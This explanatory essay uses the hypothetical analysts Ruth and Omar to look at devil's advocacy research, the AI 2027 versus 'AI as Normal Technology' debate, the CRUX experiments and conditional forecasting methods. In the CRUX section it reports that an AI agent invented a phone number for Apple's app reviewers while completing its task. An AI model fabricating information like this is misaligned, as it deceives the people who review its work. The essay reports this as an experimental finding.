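In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers then tested whether the problem was that nobody knew the advocate's real opinion. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the advocates.

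An advocate assigned to make an argument was less effective than someone who offered it as their own, even when the advocate believed it. If Ruth finds a real sceptic and asks them to "play devil's advocate", she may lose some of the benefit of having found one. It also means that even if Lena wrote exactly the scenario Omar would have written, Ruth might think less hard about it because she knows Lena is pretending.

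However, these participants had no stake in the case and had not spent years defending a low payment. Team B's members believed what they argued, but that didn't make the government's analysts more open to their views on Soviet objectives. Heuer remembered the 1976 exercise as "predictable failure and entrenched warfare". Neither of Nemeth's experiments measured whether people found the source of their disagreement, which is what Ruth wants to know.

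### What agencies know about their own methods

After misjudging Iraq's weapons programs, American intelligence agencies trained many more analysts in structured techniques. But *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND review by Artner, Girven and Bruce, found that none of the agencies studied routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or how they affected the quality of analysis.

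The reviewers read a small sample of finished papers and found the techniques in 6 of 29 CIA assessments, 4 of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council, which writes estimates for the whole government, and 8 of 20 others. The papers that used them considered a wider range of outcomes than the rest, which mostly assumed that present trends would continue. But the reviewers did not check which forecasts came true, and analysts may have chosen the techniques for questions that already had several plausible answers.

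One of the CIA papers reported a Team A/Team B exercise about a foreign country's political future. It developed both cases fully but did not say whether the analysts really disagreed or had only divided up the roles, or what signs would show which team was turning out to be right. A policymaker needs to know both. If twelve of fifteen specialists privately agreed with Team A, two cases of equal length would make the question look far more open than the specialists thought it was.

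A language model can now play the appointed opponent at almost no cost. In an experiment with 96 people in 24 groups, a model that argued against the majority broadened the discussion and improved its atmosphere. When the model instead reworded dissenting members' messages to hide who wrote them, those members often felt less safe and less satisfied. Participants seem to have found a general counterargument easier to accept than altered versions of their own arguments.

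Ruth could have a model write Omar's scenario in a few minutes, and a dozen variations by the evening. This would help her find arguments she hadn't seen. But if she instructed the model to defend 3%, she would learn only which arguments can be made for that number, and she would still have to ask Omar which of them he relies on.

### Sincere or assigned

A sincere opponent has an advantage over an assigned one in finding a crux. Omar can check which claims would move him from 3%, while Lena can only guess. He can also change his mind during the exercise, and Ruth would learn from seeing which argument did it. For the same reason, sincere opponents are asked to work together under agreed rules.

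Assigned writers are more useful for futures that nobody expects. Neither Ruth nor Omar expects fast research and firm institutions together, so someone will have to write that story on assignment. Lena also has no reputation tied to the result, so she can admit that the third year of her story makes no sense. Omar might find that hard if he had defended the story in public for years. In an organisation where everyone shares the director's opinion, an assignment also gives a junior employee permission to disagree.

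If Ruth has to use Lena, she can make the assigned dissent more like real dissent. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth praises an investment firm whose staff, before buying a stock, must spend several days writing out why their own decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. Nemeth calls this "like a clone of authentic dissent", though that is a judgement from an interview, not an experimental result. A person can also do the exercise alone, by considering the opposite of their own view.

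Lena should also show her draft to Omar, or to anyone else who believes the 3% figure, and ask where it misrepresents their view. He may refuse to write 3,000 words but agree to cross out the three worst sentences. If he replaces the explanation for why institutions hold firm, Ruth will learn more from that change than from the rest of the story.

People assigned to argue the other side can easily treat the job as a formality. One officer whom Colby's staff interviewed in 1974 warned that the role pushes people towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows they are playing a part. Another asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a dissenting case that its own writers did not believe. Marchio reports a compromise that would have limited the role to important papers on which a mistake would be harmful. A senior officer would have argued the other side from first draft to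 last, and the director would have received a written report when the harm could be serious.

One sign that Lena's assignment has become a formality is that she gets it the day before the meeting, after everyone else has finished writing. Another is that her case contains only objections Ruth has already answered. The clearest sign is that nobody has to reply to Lena's scenario, so Ruth thanks her, files it, and reports that she has considered the other side. Ruth may even come away more certain, since Artner and colleagues cite studies in which devil's advocacy made people more confident in the view they already preferred. To prevent this, Ruth can write down her estimate and her reasons before reading the scenario, and afterwards answer its strongest point in writing. People in charge will often prefer something easier, and Colby's staff found that the managers they interviewed were happiest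 with the forms of challenge that were least likely to change anything.

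## Comparing two finished accounts: AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Ruth and Omar can compare two accounts that other people have finished and defended in public, so Ruth doesn't have to ask Lena or Omar for a story. AI 2027 and *AI as Normal Technology* suit this because their writers spent much of 2025 criticising each other's work, talking, and working out what they agreed on.

### Reading two accounts side by side

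Ruth lists the claims in both accounts by date. She marks the ones both sides accept, finds the earliest one they disagree about, and looks further back for the assumption behind it. To test an assumption, she asks whether the two sides would still disagree about the later claim if they agreed about the assumption. If they would, something else is causing the disagreement.

Before she can do this, Ruth has to sort the essay's claims by type. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor present "AI is normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction and a prescription. Ruth can compare their prediction that people will keep control of AI with events in the story, but their view that people should keep control is advice, which no event could prove wrong.

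The dates in AI 2027 can also mislead Ruth, because the story moves faster than its writers' median forecasts. In the story, Agent-4 has far outpaced human researchers by September 2027, while Narayanan and Kapoor say 2027 will look much like 2025. From the documents alone, Ruth would have found a sharp near-term disagreement, but in their median forecasts the writers expected the late 2020s to go much as Narayanan and Kapoor did.

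Lining up the two accounts by events instead of years shows where they disagree. Both expect a period in which AI speeds up some parts of AI research while other parts hold back overall progress. They disagree about what happens once AI systems can do all of that research. AI 2027 predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically at that point. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits outside the AI systems, such as the time it takes to try them out on real customers, to keep progress slow.

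### The critique and the reply

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes four claims in *AI as Normal Technology*: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is impossible or meaningless, and that people can control AI without aligning it. It also rejects the essay's advice to give less weight to speculative risks and to wait before preparing for distant ones.

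Several of these disagreements depend on others. The essay's evidence for slow adoption comes largely from fields such as medicine and criminal justice, where mistakes can do serious harm. The AI Futures Project replies that its scenario only needs AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI. Even if Omar proved that hospitals will take thirty years to adopt it, the scenario would barely change. The argument about control depends on how capable AI becomes. Alexander and his colleagues accept that auditing and monitoring might work indefinitely if AI systems stay fairly weak, but they don't expect the systems to stay that way.

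The disagreement about what limits the pace of AI is more fundamental. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could collect driving experience only as fast as safety allowed. Alexander and his colleagues answer that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how much data current AI needs, and better AI could need less. A reader of the critique doubted the comparison because teenagers may have evolved abilities that a car's software has to learn from scratch, which would make the need for data harder to reduce.

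Alexander and his colleagues say their key disagreement with the essay is over recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors, and complain that the essay treats it as "something of a sideshow". In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan replied that Alexander's cruxes were quite different from theirs. They think self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. But they add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. Learning that it had happened should therefore move them somewhat, which makes it a weak crux for them, though they say it isn't one, and a strong crux for Alexander and his colleagues.

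Kapoor and Narayanan also explained why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two accounts. Each rests on a different understanding of how technology changes society, so someone who takes half of each may end up with contradictory beliefs. For the same reason, they think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

This warning against averaging two dates is useful, but it goes too far. Kapoor and Narayanan make an economic argument, that barriers to adoption will remain, and a safety argument, that controlling AI without aligning it is feasible. They say a reader can accept either without the other. So Omar could take a consistent middle position, expecting slow adoption but still worrying about control.

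Some of the disagreement is about how widely AI is already used. To show that AI is spreading quickly, the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Kapoor and Narayanan report that each side seems to become more certain as more evidence on adoption comes out. Ruth and Omar could make progress on this now by checking which doctors each survey covered and what counted as use.

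Other disagreements come from reading the same words differently. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, because people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Alexander replied that there is no reason to expect evolution on the African savanna to have brought human forecasting to its limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they were comparing AI with teams of trained people who use data and simple software, and had never meant a biological limit. After reading Alexander's reply several times, they still could not tell where they disagreed with him.

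### How Newman's objection narrowed

A similar misunderstanding was behind Steve Newman and Ryan Greenblatt's dispute over whether the slowest parts of AI research would hold back the rest, but they found it within one comment thread. Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, added up the AI 2027 team's estimates of how long people would need to reach superintelligence without help from AI or more computing power, and got well over a century. AI would have to compress that work into a few years. Newman thought AI research involved too many different activities, such as collecting data, designing tests and managing training runs, for all of it to speed up that much.

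Greenblatt replied with a thought experiment about pure mathematics, which he assumed needs no computing power. Suppose someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them all at 1,000 times human speed. Greenblatt expected mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster, even though it also involves many different tasks. Newman's argument seemed to apply to mathematics too, so if AI research was different, the reason had to be its need for computing power. The thought experiment works like a pair of very short scenarios that both have tireless expert researchers and differ only in whether chips are scarce.

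As they went on, Newman realised that he had misread "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that could do what people with that job title do. The AI 2027 team meant one that could outdo people across the work of improving AI, and Greenblatt thought it would have to be better than people at basically everything except vision. By that definition, no important activity would be left for people to do slowly.

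In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. He also said he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach, since they require so much more than he had thought. The disagreement had moved from how fast AI would improve once it could do the research to how long it would take to gain that ability.

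Newman still had two cruxes. One was how fast AI would improve at messy tasks, where success is hard to check. The other was whether AI could produce such large speedups with roughly fixed supplies of computing power, human experts and data from outside AI systems. Greenblatt had identified computing power as the main question, but it was only one of Newman's concerns. Newman wanted someone to list everything that goes into building a new model, because he knew of no complete public list. Lifland had spent time on such a list while preparing the scenario and doubted it had been worth the effort.

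Greenblatt also disagreed with parts of AI 2027, so the debate had more than two sides. He thought its speedups were too high and its estimates of the time people would need were somewhat too long. Overall, he expected slightly slower progress than AI 2027 did.

### The CSET workshop

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop about AI systems doing AI research. The participants came from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and included Thomas Larsen from the AI 2027 team, Kapoor, and Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini.

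Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini later recalled in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The participants disagreed "wildly" about the long term, but their predictions for the next few years were very similar.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the meeting, which it says lasted a day and a half. Its co-authors include Newman, Greenblatt and Larsen. Participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different ideas about how automation works.

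In one scenario, AI makes research perhaps 20% faster at first, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times faster as it takes over more of the work. In another, AI also takes over more of the work, but its discoveries are too small to keep the improvement going. In a third, which follows Amdahl's law, AI writes code and runs experiments, but progress stays manageable because people still have to plan research programmes and run data centres. In the last, which Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie, research may speed up greatly, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

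All four pictures begin with AI taking on more research tasks, which helps explain why people with such different views could not find a near-term prediction they disagreed on. If a company automated half its coding next year, that would match what all of them expected.

Toner and colleagues also concluded that both groups make assumptions that let them explain away unexpected results. Suppose an AI system struggles to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress takes this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames poor software tools that a company will soon fix. If AI instead automates more and more tasks, the person who expects slow progress can say that those tasks were the easy ones to describe and check. Ruth and Omar should therefore agree on what would count against each of them before they look at the results.

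The workshop also uncovered a disagreement that neither document makes central, about whether AI systems that can do all of AI research could do much else. That depends on how much data they need to learn a new skill, and on whether the new field requires slow trial and error, as much of medicine and engineering does. If they learn from little data and can practise in simulations, large effects could follow quickly. If not, AI companies could automate their own research and make very fast progress years before the rest of the economy goes through a slow transition. That would be another consistent middle ground between the two accounts.

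Toner and colleagues suggest tracking signs of which picture is right, such as how much computing power companies give to experiments that AI designed, and how long they use their best models internally before releasing them. Evidence for the expanding pie would include researchers continually having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do. But companies keep most of this information private, and Toner and colleagues knew of no tests of whether AI could come up with research ideas or set a research strategy. The most direct evidence that AI can run a whole research programme might appear only shortly before AI starts running one.

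### The joint statement

Carlini turned his conversations at the workshop and elsewhere into a first draft of a joint statement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen from the AI 2027 team then rewrote it with Kapoor and Narayanan until it represented everyone's views, and Asterisk published it in November 2025. The statement depends on a definition of strong AGI as AI systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

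| Period | AI 2027 team | Kapoor and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| By 2027 or 2028 | AI could beat human experts on most existing tests, some of which show how close it is to automating AI research | AI could beat them, but the tests are a poor guide to real jobs |
| Early 2029 | Probably no strong AGI, though they agree "only barely"; AI can't independently discover new science | Probably no strong AGI; AI can't independently discover new science |
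| End of 2029 | AI may still fail to book a flight reliably | AI may still fail to book a flight reliably |
| Within about ten years | More likely than not, AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent | Gradual progress, limited by the need for real-world feedback |
| The next 50 years | AI becomes more important than any earlier technology | People still outperform the best AI in many jobs |

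The agreement in the middle rows may be weaker than it looks, because the statements are loosely worded. The writers say that they would not be "that surprised" if AI could not reliably book a flight by the end of 2029. Someone who thinks this has a 30% chance of happening could agree with that statement, and so could someone who thinks it has a 90% chance. The claim about tests has the same weakness, because the writers say only that AI could succeed. Such statements usefully show that neither side rules an outcome out, but they can hide a large difference in how likely each side thinks it is.

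The statement is more informative where it links one event to another. All five writers agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that in that case their view would have failed or stopped being useful. This comes close to the if-then agreement that CFAR teaches people to look for. Both sides would describe that future similarly but disagree about whether it will happen.

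They disagree mainly about how much AI progress depends on real-world feedback. Kapoor and Narayanan don't think a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory by making its models larger. They think the systems would have to be used in the world, fail, and improve from the results, which takes time. The AI 2027 team thinks progress will speed up sharply once AI automates AI research. Soon after AI 2027 came out, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained raised a related doubt, according to the AI Futures Project. He expected superhuman scores on every public test by 2027 or 2028, but thought that some specialist data would remain with companies that had strong reasons to guard it, leaving odd gaps in what AI could do.

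Even if they settled that disagreement, they would still disagree about control. All five think alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. But Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect methods of control other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect those methods to help people manage AI's effects. Ruth and Omar could therefore agree about every date in the table and still disagree about whether people would keep control.

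The five also agree on several policies, including independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They want governments to watch for secret, rapid AI progress, which they all consider dangerous even though only one side expects it. They say they are still working together on metrics that would show in advance which of the two futures is coming.

### Essays, stories and conversations

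The story seems to have contributed little to this. None of its events, such as the theft of the model or the committee's vote, appears in the joint statement. Newman and Greenblatt argued about the definitions and estimates in the technical forecasts published with the story, and those forecasts could have been published without it.

Without the essays and replies, a reader might not have noticed that self-improvement matters much more to one side than to the other. But the longest written exchange produced misunderstandings that lasted for months, because each side answered what it thought the other had meant. Newman and Greenblatt exchanged short written comments instead, so either could ask what a word meant and get an answer before building another argument on it.

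Kapoor and Narayanan prefer conversation for the same reason. In the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, they declined to answer Alexander point by point and offered moderated discussions instead. They had taken part in eight to ten of these over the previous year. They say people find it easier to ask a stupid question when they know someone will edit the conversation before publishing it. The joint statement followed this pattern. People talked, and Carlini, who had written neither document, wrote the first draft.

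The documents still helped bring the right people together. Both had far more readers than their writers expected, and the public began to treat the two teams as opposites. If AI 2027 had been a table of probabilities, Kapoor and Narayanan might never have had a reason to meet its writers. We can't tell how much more the story contributed, because nobody ran the exchange without it.

### CRUX

In 2026 Kapoor and 16 other researchers launched a project called CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues explain in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that standard tests can mislead in both directions. A task precise enough to mark automatically is also easy to train for, so a high score may overstate what a system can do. But a capable system may also fail a test for a trivial reason, such as a website's check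 that the visitor is human.

CRUX instead gives an AI agent one long task in the real world. People can help it past incidental obstacles, and researchers afterwards study the record of what it did. In the first experiment, they asked an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent also had to post a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and deal with the review.

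The agent wrote and submitted an app for breathing exercises in 45 minutes, for about $25. It then checked every five minutes whether Apple had approved the app. Approval took ten days, and the total cost rose to about $1,000. A person had to step in once, when the agent couldn't find login details that the researchers had given it. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, who approved the app anyway. The researchers had warned Apple a month before they published the result, because spammers could use the same method to submit thousands of apps.

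Both sides of the older dispute can cite this experiment. Omar can point out that the work took 45 minutes and the approval ten days, so an institution outside the AI system set the pace. An AI agent did nearly everything a developer does, and Apple's reviewers missed a fabricated phone number, which Ruth can cite in support of her view. The experiment provides some evidence of what AI could do, but it doesn't favour either future.

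CRUX is also not the joint project that the statement promised. Its authors include Kapoor, Narayanan, Newman and Toner, but nobody from the AI 2027 team. Its stated purpose is to give early warning of abilities that may soon be widespread, which resembles a plan Kapoor and Narayanan described in September 2025 for an existing project of theirs. Kapoor and colleagues also admit that such experiments are hard to repeat and unsuitable for comparing one model with another. That makes it difficult to measure the trend someone would need to tell slow progress from fast.

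CRUX is more useful for Newman's first crux, which was how quickly AI was improving at messy tasks. The team planned a new experiment every month or two, including some on automating AI research. If the tasks keep getting harder and people have to help less often, Newman will have some of the evidence he asked for.

### What 2026 did to the shared predictions

Kapoor and colleagues report that AI has started to saturate most of the major benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. In the joint statement, all five writers had thought this might happen. Another prediction, that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029, already looks likely to be wrong.

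In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Experts had widely believed this was impossible. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional spaces. GeekRadar reported the result in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

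Someone could defend the prediction by saying that mathematics isn't science, or that AI isn't independent if people choose the problems. The five writers did not define either term, so that argument may be hard to resolve. Either way, these results don't settle the main dispute about real-world feedback. A mathematician can check a proof without treating patients or building a factory, which is why Greenblatt chose mathematics for his thought experiment.

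METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence closer to that dispute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main result, as summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

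In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers this several months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027 and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. The comparison is rough, though, because the two sets of figures measure different things. In AI 2027, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster in early 2026 and 3 times faster by January 2027, whereas METR measured how quickly finished models improved on certain tasks. METR's range runs from a very small effect to nearly the AI 2027 figure for January 2027.

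The result also has the problem that Toner and colleagues described. Someone who expects slow progress can reply that well-defined tasks were always going to speed up first. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations anyway. Better public measurements may not come soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

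The AI Futures Project, one side of the joint statement, changed its forecast five days after METR published its assessment. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress a great deal. It put the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. A year earlier, the project's members had agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

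The two camps had reached that agreement for different reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan expected strong AGI to be a long way off, while the AI 2027 team thought 2027 was plausible but had settled on a somewhat later date. AI 2027 has AI outdoing human researchers in 2027, but when the team signed the statement, they thought events would probably move more slowly. One year of faster research was enough to change the team's view. The prediction about science was wrong, or close to it, for both camps. Ruth might have considered it especially reliable because opponents agreed on it, but comparing their forecasts in 2025 would not have revealed a mistake they shared.

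## Turning branch points into conditional forecasting questions

Parts of the joint statement by Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI 2027 team use wording loose enough to hide large differences in probability. Ruth and Omar can avoid this by turning a branch point into a forecasting question, with an observable event, a date and a rule for deciding whether the event has happened. Each then estimates how likely the event is, and how likely an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be if the event happens and if it doesn't.

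Their pair of scenarios about research bottlenecks split on how much computing power each advance needs once AI systems choose the experiments. "AI gets good at choosing experiments" is too vague to settle. They had worked out that research would run ten times faster if the AI systems got the same results with about 42% of the computing, so they round that to 40% and write:

*By 31 December 2029, will an independent evaluator report that AI systems at a leading company, choosing their own experiments, matched the results of the company's researchers with no more than 40% of the computing power?*

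The resolution rule covers the cases they might otherwise quarrel about later:

- A leading company is one of the five that spent the most on AI computing in 2028.
- The evaluator must have seen the company's internal records. METR counts, and so does any other group that both of them accept.
- The comparison must cover at least 20 research problems.
- If the evaluator gives a range, its central estimate counts.
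- If nobody has published such a comparison by the deadline, the answer is no.

The last rule matters most, because companies keep this kind of information private. Ruth thinks there is a 60% chance that AI systems will be this good at choosing experiments by then, but only a two-thirds chance that an evaluator would report it if they are, so she puts the probability of a "yes" at 40%. A "no" could mean that the systems choose badly or that nobody looked. She and Omar could instead cancel the question if nobody publishes, but then they might never get an answer.

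### Making the answers add up

Call the chance of catastrophe *u* and the chance of the event *c*. Call the chance of catastrophe u₁ if the event happens and u₀ if it doesn't. By the law of total probability, the overall estimate has to equal the weighted average of the two conditional ones:

u = c × u₁ + (1 − c) × u₀

Ruth first says that a "yes" would move her estimate to 35% and a "no" would move it to 15%. She gives "yes" a 40% chance, so her average should be 0.40 × 35% + 0.60 × 15% = 23%, but she has been saying 20%. Any of these four estimates could be wrong. When she reconsiders the 15%, she realizes she was picturing a world where the AI systems choose well and nobody reports it, which accounts for only a third of her chance of a "no". She lowers the 15% to 10%, which brings the average to 20%. Omar gives "yes" a 10% chance and says it would move him to 12%, while a "no" would move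 him to 2%. His average is 3%, so his answers are already consistent.

A researcher can save time by asking for three of the numbers and calculating u₀. This gives up most of the check, but it still catches one kind of mistake. If Omar thought the event was 50% likely and would raise his probability of catastrophe to 10%, he would be giving a 5% chance to both happening, which is more than the 3% he gives to the catastrophe overall. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) checked for this mistake in their survey and asked people to revise their answers. Even experienced forecasters often made it at first.

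### Value of information

A question is informative for Ruth if she is unsure of the answer and the answer would change her estimate. Value of information (VOI) combines the two by measuring how much she expects the answer to improve her log score on the ultimate question. Her log score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

The calculation uses a measure of how far apart two probabilities are, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

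D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

It is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they separate. VOI is the average divergence between the estimate she would end up with and the one she has now:

VOI = c × D(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × D(u₀, u)

When the answers add up, this is what statisticians call the mutual information between the event and the catastrophe. The most informative question possible would be the ultimate question itself, and its value is the entropy of her current estimate:

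maximum = −u × log(u) − (1 − u) × log(1 − u)

Someone who gives the catastrophe a 0.1% chance is already nearly certain it won't happen, so even a perfect answer has a low expected value for them. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide a question's value of information (VOI) by the expected value of a perfect answer, which gives the share of their uncertainty that a person expects the question to remove.

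*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, provides two examples. The study brought together people who were concerned about AI risk and people who were sceptical of it. The examples roughly match what the median person in each group would learn from their own best question. The figures below use base-10 logarithms, as the study does.

| | Concerned | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
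| Chance of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the event | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Divergence if it happens | 0.0536 | 0.0076 |
| Divergence if it doesn't | 0.0025 | 0.0010 |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Maximum | 0.2442 | 0.0243 |
| Percentage of maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

For the concerned forecaster, VOI is 0.20 × 0.0536 + 0.80 × 0.0025 = 0.0127, which is 5.2% of 0.2442. Rosenberg and colleagues report 5.29% and 9.53% for the real participants, so the formulas reproduce their results to within rounding.

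The sceptic's question scores almost twice as high in the last row, but it carries less than a fifth as much information in absolute terms. The percentage is useful for comparing questions for one person, but is a poor guide to which of two people will change their mind more. On the question about experiments, Ruth's answers come to 9.3% of her maximum and Omar's to 7.3% of his.

The same formula can show what one person expects the other to learn. Omar thinks a "yes" is unlikely, so he doesn't expect to learn much. If Ruth replaces his 10% with her own 40% and keeps the rest of his answers, the value of the question to him more than triples. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a difference like this is an opportunity for Ruth to bet that Omar will be more surprised than he expects.

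### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative for both people without bringing them any closer. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much they should expect the answer to reduce their disagreement. The disagreement between estimates a and b is the divergence taken in both directions:

G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

VOD is their disagreement now, minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer:

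VOD = G(a, b) − [m × G(a₁, b₁) + (1 − m) × G(a₀, b₀)]

Here m is a compromise between their probabilities for the event. The odds for m are the square root of the product of the odds for their two probabilities. A negative VOD means the two should expect to disagree more once they learn the answer.

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice is 99% sure that AGI is coming and puts the chance of doom at 60%, while Bob gives 1% for each. If AGI arrived, both would put the chance of doom at 60%. If it didn't, Alice would still say 60% and Bob would say 0.4%. Their current disagreement is 1.28, which would fall to zero with AGI and rise to about 1.5 without it. Using the compromise probability of 50% for AGI, their expected disagreement is about 0.76. The VOD is the expected drop of about 0.52, or 40% of their current disagreement.

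Ruth and Omar's disagreement is 0.154 now, and would be 0.137 after a "yes" and 0.059 after a "no". She gives "yes" a 40% chance and he gives it 10%. Using a compromise of about 21%, their expected disagreement after the answer is 0.076, about half the current level. This is a good question, but only because the numbers are invented. The best question that the real camps found would remove only about 5% of their disagreement.

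The choice of scale also affects the result. After a "yes", Ruth would say 35% and Omar 12%, so the gap between them would grow from 17 percentage points to 23. On the formula's logarithmic scale, the gap would narrow slightly, because her estimate would go from nearly seven times his to about three times. Rosenberg and colleagues prefer this scale because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Someone choosing a policy might care more about the gap in percentage points.

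### The Conditional Trees study

McCaslin and colleagues, who worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, tested whether people can find informative questions by deliberately looking for them. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

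The interviewers usually asked for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and would greatly raise the person's estimate. They then asked for second and third events, at later dates such as 2050 and 2070, that would raise it further. The resulting series of events resembles a very short scenario. Several experts said that the exercise made them think in new ways. Anyone whose interview produced one of the best questions would win $1,000.

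A separate team turned the ideas into 75 questions. For each idea, the team considered several versions and looked for ways the answer could be "yes" when the expert's point had failed, or "no" when it had held. They also adjusted thresholds that made the answer too predictable. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these quick forecasts to help choose a shorter list. The same eight people then forecast the listed questions again, spending about 20 minutes on each. This stage included 13 of the questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

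Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten of the popular questions. These were the five best from the interviews and the two best from the sites:

| Question | Source | Average percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts think the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting, travelling, going online, or getting housing or work | Interviews | 3.55% |
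| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| By 2030, experts think that a pathogen able to threaten human extinction is possible and will become cheap to make | Interviews | 1.37% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence | Sites | 0.28% |
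| An AI passes the Turing test in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor | Sites | 0.27% |

Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

The ranking within the table is much less reliable, and no difference between individual questions was significant. One superforecaster produced most of the second question's score. This person put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and of the event at 0.5%, but would have raised the probability of extinction to 10% if the event happened. Half of their extinction risk therefore came from scenarios in which the event happens (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), and the question scored 25% of the maximum for them. Without that answer,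 the question's average score would be about 0.5%, but the near-term interview questions would still be roughly six times as informative as the popular ones.

The interview questions also had an advantage in the comparison, because the same eight people had helped to screen most of them for informativeness. The researchers chose the other questions for their popularity, and people who write questions for forecasting sites are usually not trying to inform anyone about extinction. So the study supports the modest conclusion that people who look for informative questions find better ones than people who look for something else. It did not test questions taken from written scenarios, which might do better or worse than interview questions.

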